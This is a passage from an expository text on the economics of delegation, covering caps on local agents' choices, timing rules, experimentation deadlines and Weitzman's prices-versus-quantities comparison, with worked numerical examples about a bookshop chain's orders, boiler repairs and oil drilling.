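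A centre can copy any other division of authority by asking each person what he knows and promising to do what he would have done with the information. Economists call this the *revelation principle*. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, credit Roger Myerson with showing in 1982 that, where the principle applies, a completely centralised organisation does at least as well as any other. Delegation can then at best match centralisation, which is a problem for a theory meant to explain why so many organisations delegate.

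The objection is sound, but a head office that promises to order ten copies more than the manager reports has given up its own judgement on every order, which is most of what delegation means. It has to keep the promise even when it knows that the town needs 30 copies and the order is for 40. So the objection shows that a centre can imitate delegation if it can commit itself firmly enough, but not that it should. Since the two arrangements give the same orders, delegating is better if the reports take any time or money to write, send and read. They can take a lot if Jensen and Meckling are right about how much the manager would have to send.

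Head office could instead commit to paying the manager to report truthfully. Ottaviani works out the payments that would make him report θ exactly, even though head office will order only θ. The lower his report, the higher the payment has to be, and the payments average b if head office can't fine him. If both sides value a unit of money as much as a unit of loss, then for b = 0.1 the average payment of 0.1 is more than head office would lose by ordering 50 copies everywhere.

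Melumad and colleagues question the assumption that contracts can be as detailed as the centre likes. They treat a contract as a list of "if this, then that" clauses. A longer list costs more to write and more for a court to interpret, and a contract that used everything the agents know would need infinitely many clauses. They therefore allow only a finite number. Under this limit, they compare two ways for a firm to buy from two suppliers who each know only their own costs. The firm can contract with both suppliers itself, or it can contract with one and let that supplier hire the other.

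Suppose the firm needs one unit and wants the cheaper supplier to make it. If each supplier can report only "high" or "low", the firm sometimes picks the more expensive one. A supplier put in charge knows his own cost exactly and can base the price he offers the other supplier on it, which Melumad and colleagues call the *flexibility gain*. But because he profits from buying cheaply, he offers too little and so keeps work that the other would do at lower cost. This is the *control loss*, and the firm can offset part of it by subsidising what he buys from the other supplier.

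Melumad and colleagues prove that the gain is at least as large as the loss, however many clauses the contract allows. Their proof requires that the parties do not mind risk, that the supplier in charge commits to his own contract before he hires the other, that the two do not collude, and that the firm can see how much of the work the supplier in charge does himself. When the firm sees only the total output, centralisation does better in their example. It also does better if any of these conditions fails and the contract can have enough clauses.

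Their reply is weaker for a single local agent. Suppose the manager can report only by ticking one of two boxes. Head office could then choose between only two order sizes, and would lose at least 1/48, or about 0.021, on average, even if it could commit in advance to any response to each report. Letting the manager with b = 0.1 choose any order size loses 0.010. But if the contract also limited him to two order sizes, he would do no better than a head office that ordered those sizes based on his report. The case for delegating to one person therefore depends on his actions being able to vary more finely than his reports, as they usually can when he deals with customers all day and sends head office one email a week.

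### Estimating the information gap and the bias

To apply any of this, head office needs a rough idea of how much more the manager knows and how far his choices would differ from its own. It can estimate both from past decisions if someone can work out afterwards what the right order would have been.

Suppose head office reconstructs the right order for each of 40 past titles from sales, returns and customers' requests. Its own forecasts were right on average, with a typical error of 25 copies. The manager's orders were ten copies too high on average, which is an estimate of his bias. His errors typically varied by 12 copies around that average, which is a measure of what he doesn't know. The average squared error is 25² = 625 for head office and 10² + 12² = 244 for the manager, so he should decide. His bias would have to reach almost 22 copies before head office did better by deciding alone.

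The right order is hard to reconstruct. A shop that sold all of its 20 copies might have sold 50 if it had stocked more, so sales figures make a manager who orders generously look more biased than he is. Head office could give a buyer the evidence the manager had at the time, including the book club and the author who lives nearby, and ask what she would have ordered. The difference between her answer and his order measures his bias better than the difference between his order and head office's original forecast, because the latter also reflects what head office didn't know.

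The history also has to come from orders the manager was free to choose. If head office used to cut every request by a fifth, managers will have learned to pad their requests, and the padding would disappear once they could decide for themselves. If head office gave freedom only to its best managers, their record will make the others look better than they are. Letting managers at randomly selected shops choose their own orders for a few months would avoid both problems.

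Head office should check the direction of each manager's errors separately. If a manager over-orders nearly every title, head office can predict his bias, and the table applies to him, or he might keep the decision with a cap on his orders. If some managers order too many copies and others too few, and head office can't tell in advance which kind it is dealing with, asking becomes more attractive relative to delegating. An average over all the shops would hide these differences, because if half the managers ordered 20 copies too many and half ordered 20 too few, the chain would appear to have no bias.

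Gautier and Paolini point out in *Delegation and Information Revelation* that delegating a first decision can supply information for a later one. If head office knows that a manager over-orders by ten copies and he orders 40, it learns that the town needs 30 and can use that figure when it plans the author's tour. The inference is safe only if the manager doesn't care where the author goes, because if he wants her in his shop, he may order 60 to make demand look higher.

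## Setting limits on what the local agent may choose

So far the manager has either chosen his order freely or left it to head office. Head office could also let him choose but forbid some orders, such as anything above 90 copies. The economist Bengt Holmström formalised this idea in work from 1977 and 1984. In his formulation, the centre first announces a *delegation set*, the list or range of actions the local agent may choose from. The agent then observes local conditions and picks the action he likes best from that set. As in the standard example, the centre can't pay him for his choice or overrule it afterwards.

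A delegation set can have any shape. If it contains only one action, the centre has in effect decided alone, and if it contains every action, the agent is free. The centre could also offer a few separate options, or a range with a gap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) credits Holmström with proving that in the standard example the best set is a single unbroken range, or *interval*. Our manager always wants too many copies, so head office only needs to limit him from above, with a *cap*. *Random Cap* gives spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and maximum tariffs in trade agreements as real examples.

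### The best cap in the standard example

Call the cap c. The manager orders θ + b when that is below c, and otherwise he orders c. The cap therefore binds whenever θ is above c − b, and the centre's average loss is

b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ,

where the integral runs from c − b to 1. The first term covers the cases in which the manager gets what he wants and the centre loses b², as it does under full delegation. The second covers the cases in which he orders c.

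Now suppose head office raises the cap by one copy. Orders change only where the cap binds, and there they all rise by one copy. This helps in towns that need more than c copies and hurts in towns that need fewer. The two effects balance when the cap equals the average right action in the cases where it binds. Those cases run from c − b to 1, so

c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

With b = 0.1, head office should cap orders at 90 copies. The cap limits the order when the town needs between 80 and 100 copies, and the average need in those towns is also 90.

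To find the loss, note that the best cap binds in a share 2b of all cases. In those cases the right action lies within b of the cap on either side, and the average squared error is b²/3. In the remaining cases the error is b, so the total is

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − (4/3)b³.

The formula holds for b up to 1/2. Deciding alone still loses 0.083 whatever the bias.

| Bias (b) | Best cap | Share of cases at the cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss without a cap |
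|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The cap matters most at middling biases. With b = 0.3, head office would rather decide alone than leave the manager free, but if it lets him order up to 70 copies, it loses only 0.054. He still orders too many for quiet towns, but his orders there follow local demand, and the cap prevents the worst over-ordering elsewhere. At b = 0.5, discretion no longer helps. Even a manager whose town needs no copies wants 50, so he always orders the maximum, and the best maximum is the 50 copies head office would have ordered anyway.

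The best cap is low enough to cause some shortages, so it is below 100 copies, the most any town needs. A cap of 100 captures only half of the benefit, whatever the bias, because a manager who wants 110 copies for a town that needs 100 also wants 100 for a town that needs 90. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) points out that when the right action is very high, both sides would prefer an action above the cap. Head office still shouldn't allow it, because the manager would also use the higher limit in towns that don't need it.

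A cap can make it worth delegating even when the centre already knows a good deal. When every town needed between 45 and 75 copies, a uniform order, with an average squared error of 75, beat a free manager who wanted ten too many. With a cap of 65, ten below the top of the range, the same manager's average squared error is about 56. The manager can order the number they want only a third of the time, compared with 80% of the time when towns could need anything from 0 to 100. The right amount of discretion therefore depends on the size of the bias relative to the centre's uncertainty, and it falls to zero once the bias reaches half the width of the range.

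### When a single range is best

Holmström's result assumed that every right action is equally likely. *Random Cap* gives an example in which a cap does badly. Suppose half of all titles need 40 copies and half need 90, and the manager wants ten more each time. Head office could permit only two orders, 40 and 90. A manager who wants 50 copies will then order 40, the closer of the two, and one who wants 100 will order 90, so head office gets the right order every time. No cap can do this, because a cap that allows 90 also allows 50. The best cap loses 0.005 on average, and a permitted set with a gap still does better than any cap if a few titles need some number in between.

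A gap in the permitted orders helps only if it leads far more managers to order less than to order more. Suppose head office forbids orders between 40 and 50 copies. Managers who wanted 42 order 40, which is closer to what their towns need, while those who wanted 48 order 50, which is further away. If the two groups are the same size, the average order doesn't change and individual orders fit their towns less well, so the gap does harm.

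Ball and Gao show that when the bias, b, is constant, a single range is best if the density of the right action never falls, in proportion to its own height, faster than 1/b. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a bias of ten copies, the frequency of each level of need can fall by up to about 10% for every extra copy, and with a bias of 30 copies, by only about 3%. The condition is therefore easier to meet when interests are close. Kleiner shows that a single range is also best for any "log-concave" distribution, such as the uniform distribution or the bell curve. The bell curve qualifies even though its density falls very fast at the top, because the cap already binds there.

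Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, allow the bias to vary with local conditions in any way. Their test uses a quantity that they call the *backward bias*, which *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates. For each θ, take the action the agent would want at θ, subtract the average right action over all cases up to θ, and multiply by the probability of those cases. If the resulting curve is strictly convex, meaning that it gets steeper as θ rises, the best set has no gap. In the standard example the curve is

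θ(θ + b − θ/2) = bθ + θ²/2,

which is convex whatever the bias. Alonso and Matouschek find that the conditions for a single range hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

The way the bias varies can also make a gap in the permitted choices useful. A cautious manager who dislikes unusual orders might want 40 copies for a town that needs none, 60 for a town that needs 100, and something in between for the rest. If head office leaves him free, it loses 0.053. If it allows only orders of 25 or 75, he has to act on what he knows, picking 25 for every town that needs fewer than 50 and 75 for the others, and the loss falls to 0.021. Ball and Gao report a general version of this result from Melumad and Shibano (1991), who studied a uniform distribution and a bias that changes steadily with local conditions. A single range is best if the bias changes slowly, and a set of two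 points is best if it changes fast enough. Amador and Bagwell (2013) later found conditions under which a single range is best without assuming squared losses, so the case for caps doesn't depend on that assumption.

Whether a better-aligned agent should have more discretion, as common sense suggests, also depends on the shape of the set of permitted choices. Holmström showed in 1984 that this rule holds fairly generally if the centre offers a single range. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) notes that it can fail if the set has gaps.

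### Using a gap to make the agent find out

So far we have assumed that the manager knows what his town needs. In practice he may have to talk to customers and look up past sales to find out, and head office can't see whether he did. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent starts out uninformed, and more effort makes him more likely to learn the right action. The delegation set therefore affects both how much he learns and how he uses it.

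A manager with b = 0.1 and no cap who learns nothing expects the town to need 50 copies and orders 60. If head office forbids every order between 40 and 80, he has to order 40 or 80, and either is 20 copies from what he wants. If he finds out what the town needs, he usually wants an order outside the forbidden range, so he loses little from the ban. By the standard example's measure, the ban raises the benefit to him of finding out from 0.083 to 0.118, or by about 40%.

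If the ignorant manager orders 40 copies instead of his original 60, head office is no worse off, because both are 10 copies away from 50. When he is informed, the gap raises head office's loss from 0.010 to 0.015, because he has to round some orders. If he would have been informed half the time without the gap, the gap lowers head office's average loss only if it raises that chance above 53%.

Ball and Gao find that the best set takes one of three forms. When the bias is small, the set has a cap and a gap around the order an uninformed agent would most like. When the bias is large, the best cap can be low enough to rule out that order, and a range with no gap is then best as long as extra incentives do little to increase the agent's effort. When learning takes a lot of effort, the centre may add a single option that both sides consider too high in every case. The agent takes it only when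 he learns that the right action is very high, and the prospect of using it makes him more willing to learn.

They also show that, for a range of effort costs, the centre prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. An unbiased manager who knows nothing would order 50 copies, as head office would want, so any gap that makes ignorance worse for him hurts head office just as much.

### Limiting several decisions together

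Head office can limit the effect of a manager's bias by linking his decisions. Suppose he orders two new novels, the towns' needs for them are unrelated, and his bias is the same for both. If b is 0.5 or more, separate caps would leave him no discretion. Kleiner proves that head office should instead fix the total and let him divide it. In the standard example, the best total is 100 copies.

The manager would like more of both books, but each extra copy of one now means one fewer copy of the other. His biases cancel out, so he divides the copies according to local demand. If the town needs 70 of one and 30 of the other, he orders that. If it needs 90 and 50, he orders 70 and 30 and runs short of both. The average loss per title is 1/24, or 0.042, which is half the loss from deciding alone, and it stays the same however large the bias.

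Fixing the total this way beats the best separate caps whenever b is above 1/4. Kleiner shows that when b is below 1/2, head office can do better still with a set whose boundary is curved, so that the rate at which the manager may trade one book for the other depends on how many of each he orders. Such a rule would be hard to explain to a shop manager. A fixed total works better as the number of titles grows, because high demand for some offsets low demand for others. With n unrelated titles, and ignoring that orders can't be negative, a fixed total of 50n copies loses 1/(12n) per title. For ten titles this is 0.0083, slightly less than the loss per title under the best separate caps for a manager with b = 0.1.

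Two of these assumptions matter a good deal. If the manager loves crime fiction and overorders it more than other books, he will spend the total on crime. Kleiner would make each title count against the budget in proportion to the bias, so a crime novel would use up more of it. The need for different titles may also rise and fall together, for example when a new factory brings in readers of every kind. A total that suits the average month is then wrong for all of them at once. *Prior-Free Delegation* finds that a centre gains nothing from linking sufficiently similar decisions if it knows nothing about how the needs are distributed or related and plans for the worst case.

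A limit can also link two features of a purchase, such as its price and quantity. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) considers an organisation that buys through one of its divisions. The division knows how useful the goods are but cares too little about their cost. Under some assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation needs only to publish a maximum price for each quantity and can let the division negotiate freely below it.

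### Limits for someone who can refuse

In Holmström's problem, the centre gives discretion in order to use the agent's knowledge. Kartik and colleagues study a proposer who gives it to win consent. He wants a large change from the status quo but needs the agreement of someone whose wishes he doesn't know. He can offer a menu to the other party, who picks an option or vetoes them all. A legislature does something similar when it authorises spending up to some amount and lets the executive choose the level.

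For example, suppose the chain sells through independent shops that can refuse a title altogether, and head office wants each to take as many copies as possible, up to 100. Some shops would like 30 copies and the others 70. If head office offers only 100 copies, the first group refuses and the second accepts, since 100 is closer to 70 than zero is. If it instead offers a menu of any number from 60 to 100, the first group accepts 60, which is no further from 30 than zero is, and the second takes 70. When half the shops belong to each group, head office sells an average of 65 copies per shop with the menu and 50 with the single offer. When 80% of the shops would like 70 copies, it sells an average of 68 with the menu and 80 with the single offer.

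As the shops' wishes move closer to head office's, head office offers them less choice, because it was compromising only to avoid refusals and these have become less likely. Kartik and colleagues prove this for menus made up of a single range. Wide discretion alone therefore doesn't show that a centre trusts its agent, since the centre may only fear that the agent will refuse.

### What the best cap takes for granted

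Head office needs to know the bias to calculate 1 − b. If it thinks the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, it sets the cap at 90 copies instead of 70 and loses 0.063, which is still better than deciding alone. If it thinks the bias is 0.3 when it is really 0.1, it loses 0.015, more than the 0.010 it would lose with no cap. A tight cap is therefore a poor precaution when the manager may turn out to be nearly unbiased. With an AI agent, the centre may not even know the direction of the bias. The centre also benefits from knowing the distribution of needs. *Random Cap* considers a centre that knows only the average right action and guards against the worst case, and finds that the centre should draw the cap at random from a chosen distribution and announce the result. The draw is a hedge, because any fixed cap does especially badly under some distribution of needs.

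The best cap also requires head office to commit to accepting orders, but only those below the cap. If the manager with b = 0.1 orders 60 copies, head office can work out that the town needs 50, so it will want to cut the order. If he orders the maximum of 90, head office knows only that the town needs between 80 and 100, so it would choose 90 itself. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, find that a cap with freedom below it is still the best arrangement when the bias is small, even if the centre can only partly bind itself.

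Payments could make the cap unnecessary. If head office charged the shop 2b for each unit ordered, measured in the same terms as the losses, the manager would want exactly θ. Many organisations can't charge their staff like this, but they can make some choices tedious. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, show that the best arrangement sometimes attaches pointless paperwork to certain actions, even though the centre bears part of the burden because it has to keep the job worth taking. Head office might let managers order more than 90 copies if they fill in a long form, expecting that only those with a real need would bother.

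### Signs of a badly set limit

Even the best cap can bind often. In the standard example it binds in a fifth of cases when b = 0.1 and in three-fifths when b = 0.3, so a cluster of orders at the cap is, on its own, weak evidence that the cap is too low. Head office should estimate what the town really needed for each order placed at the cap, then raise the cap if the average need is above it and lower the cap if the average is below. With squared losses this test works for any distribution of needs, and head office doesn't have to know the bias. It does have to allow for shops that sold out, because their sales understate what they needed and would make the cap look too high.

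A manager who orders the maximum in busy and quiet months alike is a different problem. His bias may be so large that giving him discretion is worthless, or his wishes may not depend on local conditions. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) points out that in the second case no single range of permitted orders can reveal what he knows, because he will always choose the same end of it. Moving the cap won't help much, so head office could try fixing a total across several titles instead.

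A cap that no order ever reaches has no direct effect, so head office should check whether orders are too high on average. If they are, the cap is too loose. If they aren't, the manager may have little bias and need no cap, though a limit meant to stop a rare disaster, such as an order with an extra zero, is still worth keeping. Managers may also stay well below the cap because they have learned that somebody queries large orders. The real limit is then lower than the written one, and head office should test the real one instead.

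Sometimes the level of the cap is right but its scope is wrong. If a manager orders 80 copies of the same title twice in one week, the manager is probably splitting the order to get round a per-order cap, and head office should cap the title's total instead. If city shops always order up to the cap and village shops never come near it, their needs differ too much for a single cap, and each group should have its own.

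## Deciding who chooses the time to act

A manager who orders too few books today can order more tomorrow, but one who waits too long to act can't go back and act earlier. Each week of waiting removes one possible date for both the centre and the local agent. Head office also learns from the wait. If a manager has agreed to speak up when a job needs doing, each week of silence suggests that the job isn't yet urgent by his standards.

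For example, a boiler in one of the shops needs a repair, and the right time is equally likely to be any of weeks 1 to 10. Repairing it earlier wastes a part that would have lasted longer, and repairing it later risks a cold shop. Head office loses one unit for each week the repair is early or late. The shop manager knows the right week, but he prefers to act two weeks early because people will blame him for a breakdown.

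If head office fixes the date in advance, week 5 and week 6 are equally good, with an average cost of 2.5. If it leaves the manager free, he acts two weeks early whenever the repair is due in week 3 or later. He can't act before week 1, so he is only one week early for a repair due in week 2 and on time for one due in week 1. The average cost is 1.7. If head office forbids him to act before week 2, or before week 3, the cost falls to 1.6. Forbidding him to act before week 4 would bring it back to 1.7, because too many urgent repairs would be late.

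An earliest date works like a cap, except that it sets a lower limit instead of an upper one. Timing differs from other choices when head office tries to keep the decision and ask for advice.

### An agent who prefers to act late

Suppose the manager dislikes having engineers in his shop and prefers to act two weeks late. If he chose when to act, head office would lose 2 each time. Head office could instead keep the decision and ask him to write when the boiler needs repair.

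If the manager writes in week 6, head office can work out that the right week was week 4. Since week 4 has passed and further delay makes things worse, it orders the repair at once. The manager can foresee this, so he writes in exactly the week he prefers. If he has not written by the end of week 7, the right week must be between week 6 and week 10. Head office then gains nothing by waiting for him, so it repairs the boiler in week 8, the middle of that range. The average cost is 1.6, the same as if head office had let him choose the week, with week 8 as the deadline.

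Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, prove this result in a richer model. An oil firm has to decide when to drill a well. Everyone can see the oil price, X, which rises and falls at random, but only the regional manager knows how much oil the well holds, θ. Drilling costs I and yields θX. If the firm knew θ, it would drill when the price first reached

X = (β/(β − 1)) × I/θ,

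where β is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and on how the price moves. With the values that Grenadier and colleagues use in a figure, β/(β − 1) is about 1.92. The firm would therefore wait until the oil was worth nearly twice the cost of drilling, because drilling is irreversible and the price might still fall.

In the same figure, the well holds between 0.15 and 1 unit of oil, and drilling costs 1. The manager behaves as if drilling cost 25% more than it does, so he waits until the oil is worth 2.4 times the true cost. The firm's best policy is to wait for his recommendation until the price reaches about 9.6. If he has not recommended drilling by then, the firm can infer that the well holds at most 0.25 units. It then drills, because the remaining uncertainty is too small for his advice to be worth further delay.

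This is also the best rule the firm could have chosen if it could bind itself in advance. In earlier sections, a centre that asked for advice did worse than one that could commit, because it used the advice against the person who gave it. Here the passage of time prevents that. Grenadier and colleagues conclude that delegation adds nothing when the agent prefers to act late. The centre can keep *formal authority* (the right to decide) while the agent has much of the *real authority* (effective control over what happens). If the agent's bias is very large, the centre does better to ignore him and drill at its own best guess of the right time.

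The firm also gains if it might discover the size of the well by itself. The manager then has less reason to hold back, because the firm may find out and drill before he speaks, so he recommends drilling sooner. Even an occasional independent inspection therefore improves his advice in the months without one.

The argument holds only if head office cannot backdate the decision. If it could, as it can with a pay rise, the manager would be giving away information that head office could use against him. Head office must also read his message and act promptly, although a predictable delay does no harm, because a manager who knows that approval takes two weeks will write two weeks sooner.

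### An agent who prefers to act early

If the manager who wants the boiler repaired two weeks early writes "now" in week 5, head office works out that the repair is due in week 7 and can still wait until then. He foresees this and writes in week 3 instead, and his message soon becomes as unreliable as an inflated book order. Because a centre can always postpone, the passage of time does not help it commit to following his advice.

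The difference is large in a small example in Grenadier and colleagues' paper. It replaces the right action in the standard example with the right date, and gives the agent a bias of 1/8 towards acting either early or late. If the agent can report only once, at the start, the centre loses about 0.036 in either case. Letting an agent with a late bias report as time passes cuts the loss to 0.013. For an agent with an early bias, Grenadier and colleagues show in a version of the oil model that the best outcome from continuous reporting is no better than the best from a single report.

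The centre then does better by delegating. In the small example, it loses 0.016 by letting the agent choose freely, less than half of what it loses by asking him once. It can do better still by keeping the decision for a while and handing it over later. In the oil model, the firm refuses to drill until the price reaches a certain level and lets the manager choose from then on. This matches the best rule the firm could commit to. But the firm has to hand over the right to decide, because if it only promised to listen to him, it could still postpone drilling.

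So a centre needs to know whether the agent tends to act too early or too late. Grenadier and colleagues describe a product manager who wants to build an empire and launches too soon, and a plant manager who delays closing his plant because he would have to move house. On their results, head office should consider letting the product manager decide when to launch, but should decide for itself when to close the plant. Escobar and Zhang mention drug makers, who have less reason than the American regulator to spend time learning whether a new drug works. Impatience has the same effect as any other reason for acting early.

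An agent's preference for acting early or late matters only relative to the centre's. If a chief executive is impatient and her subordinate is unbiased, he will want to act later than she does. She can keep the final say and will still act at the right time, because by the time he recommends acting, she sees no reason to wait.

### How long an agent may go on trying

Some timing decisions are about when to stop. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies an agent who runs a trial that may never succeed and wants to continue it for longer than the centre does. Suppose a firm lets a team look for buyers for a new device. If demand exists, a large order arrives about once a year. No order ever comes without demand, so a single order proves that demand exists. The firm doesn't know the team's estimate, p, of the chance that demand exists.

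Each month without an order lowers p. Either side would give up when it reached

p* = r/(r + (λ + r)η),

where r is the discount rate, λ is the rate at which orders arrive if demand exists, and η is the net gain from a good project relative to its cost. To put numbers on this, let r be 0.1 a year, λ be 1, and η be 0.25 for the firm and 0.5 for the team. The firm would stop when p fell to 27% and the team when it fell to 15%. Starting from the same estimate, the team would go on for about eight months longer.

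The firm can't pay the team to stop sooner. Guo finds that the firm's best policy is a deadline, under a condition on how the starting estimates are distributed. The team may stop earlier, but it must stop at the deadline unless it has had a success. In this example, a single order counts as a success and removes the deadline. When successes are encouraging but not conclusive, each one extends the deadline.

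If the team's starting estimate is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%, Guo's formula gives a deadline of about 18 months. A team that starts at 30% gives up on its own after ten months, though the firm would have stopped it after two if it had known the estimate. A team that starts at 80% has to stop at 18 months, though the firm would have let it run for 29 had it known. Pessimistic teams therefore search for too long, and the most optimistic ones not long enough. The deadline is a compromise among the teams still searching when it arrives, whose starting estimates average 63%.

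Guo's rule is also time-consistent, meaning the firm never wants to change it along the way. The teams that stop early have wasted months the firm can't recover, and those still going are the hopeful ones, so the firm is content to let them run until the deadline. Grenadier and colleagues point out that the rule would not be time-consistent if the agent preferred to stop sooner than the centre does.

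Guo cites Google Wave, a heavily promoted communication tool that Google cancelled in August 2010 after it missed a goal its executives had set. The case shows a firm enforcing such a deadline, but it doesn't show whether the deadline was well chosen.

### Agents who learn in stages

In the models so far, the agent has all his private information from the start. Krähmer and Kováč (2016), whose model Ball and Gao summarise, consider an agent who begins with a hint, agrees the rules with the centre, and only then learns exactly what the right action is. The centre can make him pick one of several delegation sets while he has only the hint. Their model covers decisions in general but is easy to apply to dates.

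Suppose the manager who prefers to act early knows before week 1 only whether the repair is due in weeks 1 to 5 or in weeks 6 to 10. Head office asks him to choose at once between a repair in week 3 and the right to pick any week from week 7 onwards. If the repair is due in weeks 1 to 5, he chooses week 3. If it is due in weeks 6 to 10, he takes the later option, because week 3 would usually be too early even for him. The average cost is 1.2, compared with 1.6 when head office sets a single earliest date.

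He has to choose from the menu before he knows the exact week. If he could wait, he would take week 3 for a repair due in week 6 and be three weeks early. The menu also works so well because his hint is never wrong about the half. If it could be wrong, he might commit to week 3 and then find the repair was due in week 9. This example is tidier than Krähmer and Kováč's own results, in which a single range is enough when the bias is small, and a menu that does better includes sets that aren't single ranges.

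### Choosing between a date, a trigger, a window and free timing

A centre can fix the date itself or name a *trigger*, a condition that starts the action whenever it occurs. It can also leave the timing to the agent, either entirely or within a *window* that has an earliest date, a latest date or both.

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | How a wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Other people have to plan around the date, or the agent's bias is very large. | Agents can say beforehand which actions will come at the wrong time, and they turn out to be right. |
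| Trigger | Both sides can observe something closely tied to the right moment. | Trouble starts before the condition occurs, or agents find ways to bring it about. |
| Window | The agent knows much more than the centre but has a substantial bias. | Actions at one edge of the window nearly all miss in the same direction. |
| Free timing | The bias is small compared with the centre's uncertainty, and nobody else depends on the date. | Actions keep coming too early, or keep coming too late, or they surprise people who needed notice. |

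In the boiler example, a fixed date is worth considering on its own merits only if the manager's bias is large. If he preferred to act four weeks early, leaving him free to choose would cost 3, compared with 2.5 for a fixed date. Even then, letting him choose any date from week 4 onwards would cost 2.4. The better reason for a fixed date is usually that others rely on it, as when one engineer has to visit twenty shops in turn.

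A trigger can do better than any of these if both sides can observe the right information. Suppose the boiler has a gauge that is equally likely to turn red a week before the right week, in that week, or a week after it. Repairing when it turns red costs 0.67 on average, and head office needs no advice. In the oil model, a price at which to drill is a better instruction than a date, because nobody knows when the oil price will reach that level. But if the manager can turn the gauge red by running the boiler hard for a day, head office has unintentionally let him choose when to repair.

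To set a window, head office needs to know whether the agent leans early or late. An agent who leans early needs an earliest date. For one who leans late, head office can set a deadline, or keep the decision and act when the agent says to. If head office knows that the manager is off by two weeks but not in which direction, it can allow any week from 3 to 8, with a loss of 1.6 either way. An AI agent's permission with a start date and an expiry date is a window of this kind.

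Like a cap, a window can be right even if many actions fall at its edge. With week 3 as the earliest date, the manager who leans early acts in week 3 in half of all cases, and the date is right if about as many of those repairs come too late as too early. A firm that uses Guo's rule should expect to stop some promising projects at the deadline, and should extend the deadline only if the projects it stops are worth continuing on average.

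Deadlines can also change how people use their time. *Execution v Training* models an agent who can attempt a project directly or train first, and finds that a deadline favours the simpler direct route as time runs short. If a firm sees teams drop their more ambitious approaches in the last few months, its deadline may be too short for the work it wants, even if every team finishes on time.

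## Coordinating several local agents

A manager who knows his own town perfectly can still choose badly if the right choice also depends on what other managers do. For example, twenty shops that share one engineer need a timetable, even if every manager knows best when his own boiler will fail. The Israeli brigades that failed to support each other in 1956 seem to have had this problem. A *spillover* is an effect that one unit's decision has on another unit's results. Where spillovers are large, the centre has to consider how local decisions fit together as well as how well each suits local conditions.

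### Stating the target as a quantity or a price

Suppose the bookshop chain has a workshop that makes display stands for new shops, and only the workshop knows what they cost to make. Head office can either order 100 stands or name a price per stand and let the workshop, which keeps any profit, decide how many to make. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares these two instructions. If head office knew the costs, the two would be equivalent, because it could name the price at which the workshop would choose to make exactly 100. They differ when head office is unsure of the costs and cannot change its instruction for a while.

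Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

*Marginal cost* is the cost of making one more unit, and *marginal benefit* is what that unit is worth to the centre. C″ is how much marginal cost rises with each extra unit. B″ is the corresponding change in marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra stand is worth less than the one before. σ² is the variance of the centre's error in estimating marginal cost. Setting a price works better when Δ is positive, and setting a quantity works better when Δ is negative. The formula is an approximation that treats C″ and B″ as constant over the relevant range.

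Let C″ be 2 and B″ be −1, and suppose marginal cost is either $40 higher or $40 lower than head office expected, so σ² is 1,600. When it is higher, a workshop facing a price makes 20 fewer stands. The first stand it drops would have cost $40 more than the price and the last hardly any more, so the average saving is $20 a stand, or $400 in total. But stands become more valuable as they become scarcer, so the missing 20 were worth an average of $10 more than the price, which costs the chain $200. The chain is therefore $200 better off with the price than with a fixed order, which equals σ²/8. When marginal cost is lower than expected, the workshop makes 20 extra stands and the gain is again $200.

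Now let B″ be −3. The missing stands were worth $30 more than the price on average, so the chain gives up $600 to save $400. The fixed order is better by $200, or σ²/8.

A steeply falling marginal benefit means that the centre badly needs one particular amount. Weitzman's example is a specialised ball bearing that a large manufacturer makes for itself. If it makes too few, machines and workers stand idle along the line, while any surplus goes into storage. He concluded that setting quantities suits decisions that need close coordination. Setting quantities also works well when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small mistake in the price then changes output a lot. If the chain could buy or sell any number of stands outside at a fixed price, B″ would be zero and head office should pass that price on to the workshop.

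Uncertainty about benefits doesn't appear in the formula, because neither a price nor a fixed order responds to it. It does matter if stands tend to be expensive to make just when the chain needs them most. A price would then cut output at the wrong time, which is another reason to prefer a fixed order.

Having several producers strengthens the case for a price over fixed orders. Suppose two similar workshops make the stands, their costs vary independently, and their combined output has the same slopes as in the second example. The price is now better than fixed orders by σ²/16, whereas with one workshop it was worse by σ²/8. A single price shifts work to whichever workshop has lower costs, and the changes in their output partly cancel in the total. If the correlation between their costs is above one third, fixed orders are better again. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman,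 2019) extends the comparison to governments whose pollution affects each other. If their uncertainties are independent, each government can still apply the original test to its own costs and benefits.

Head office could also fix the total and let the workshops trade their quotas. This makes sense if both make the same stand, but *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that trading is never the best choice when the products are complements or when their benefits are unrelated. If one workshop makes tables and the other makes chairs, and the cost of chairs rises, they would trade quotas to make more tables and fewer chairs, even though each table needs chairs.

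Weitzman observed that private firms almost never manage their internal supply by setting prices, and that Ford and General Motors tried it in the 1960s and gave up. He admitted that this was weak evidence against prices in general, because strong spillovers may be why those activities are inside one firm.

### When each unit has to adapt and to fit in

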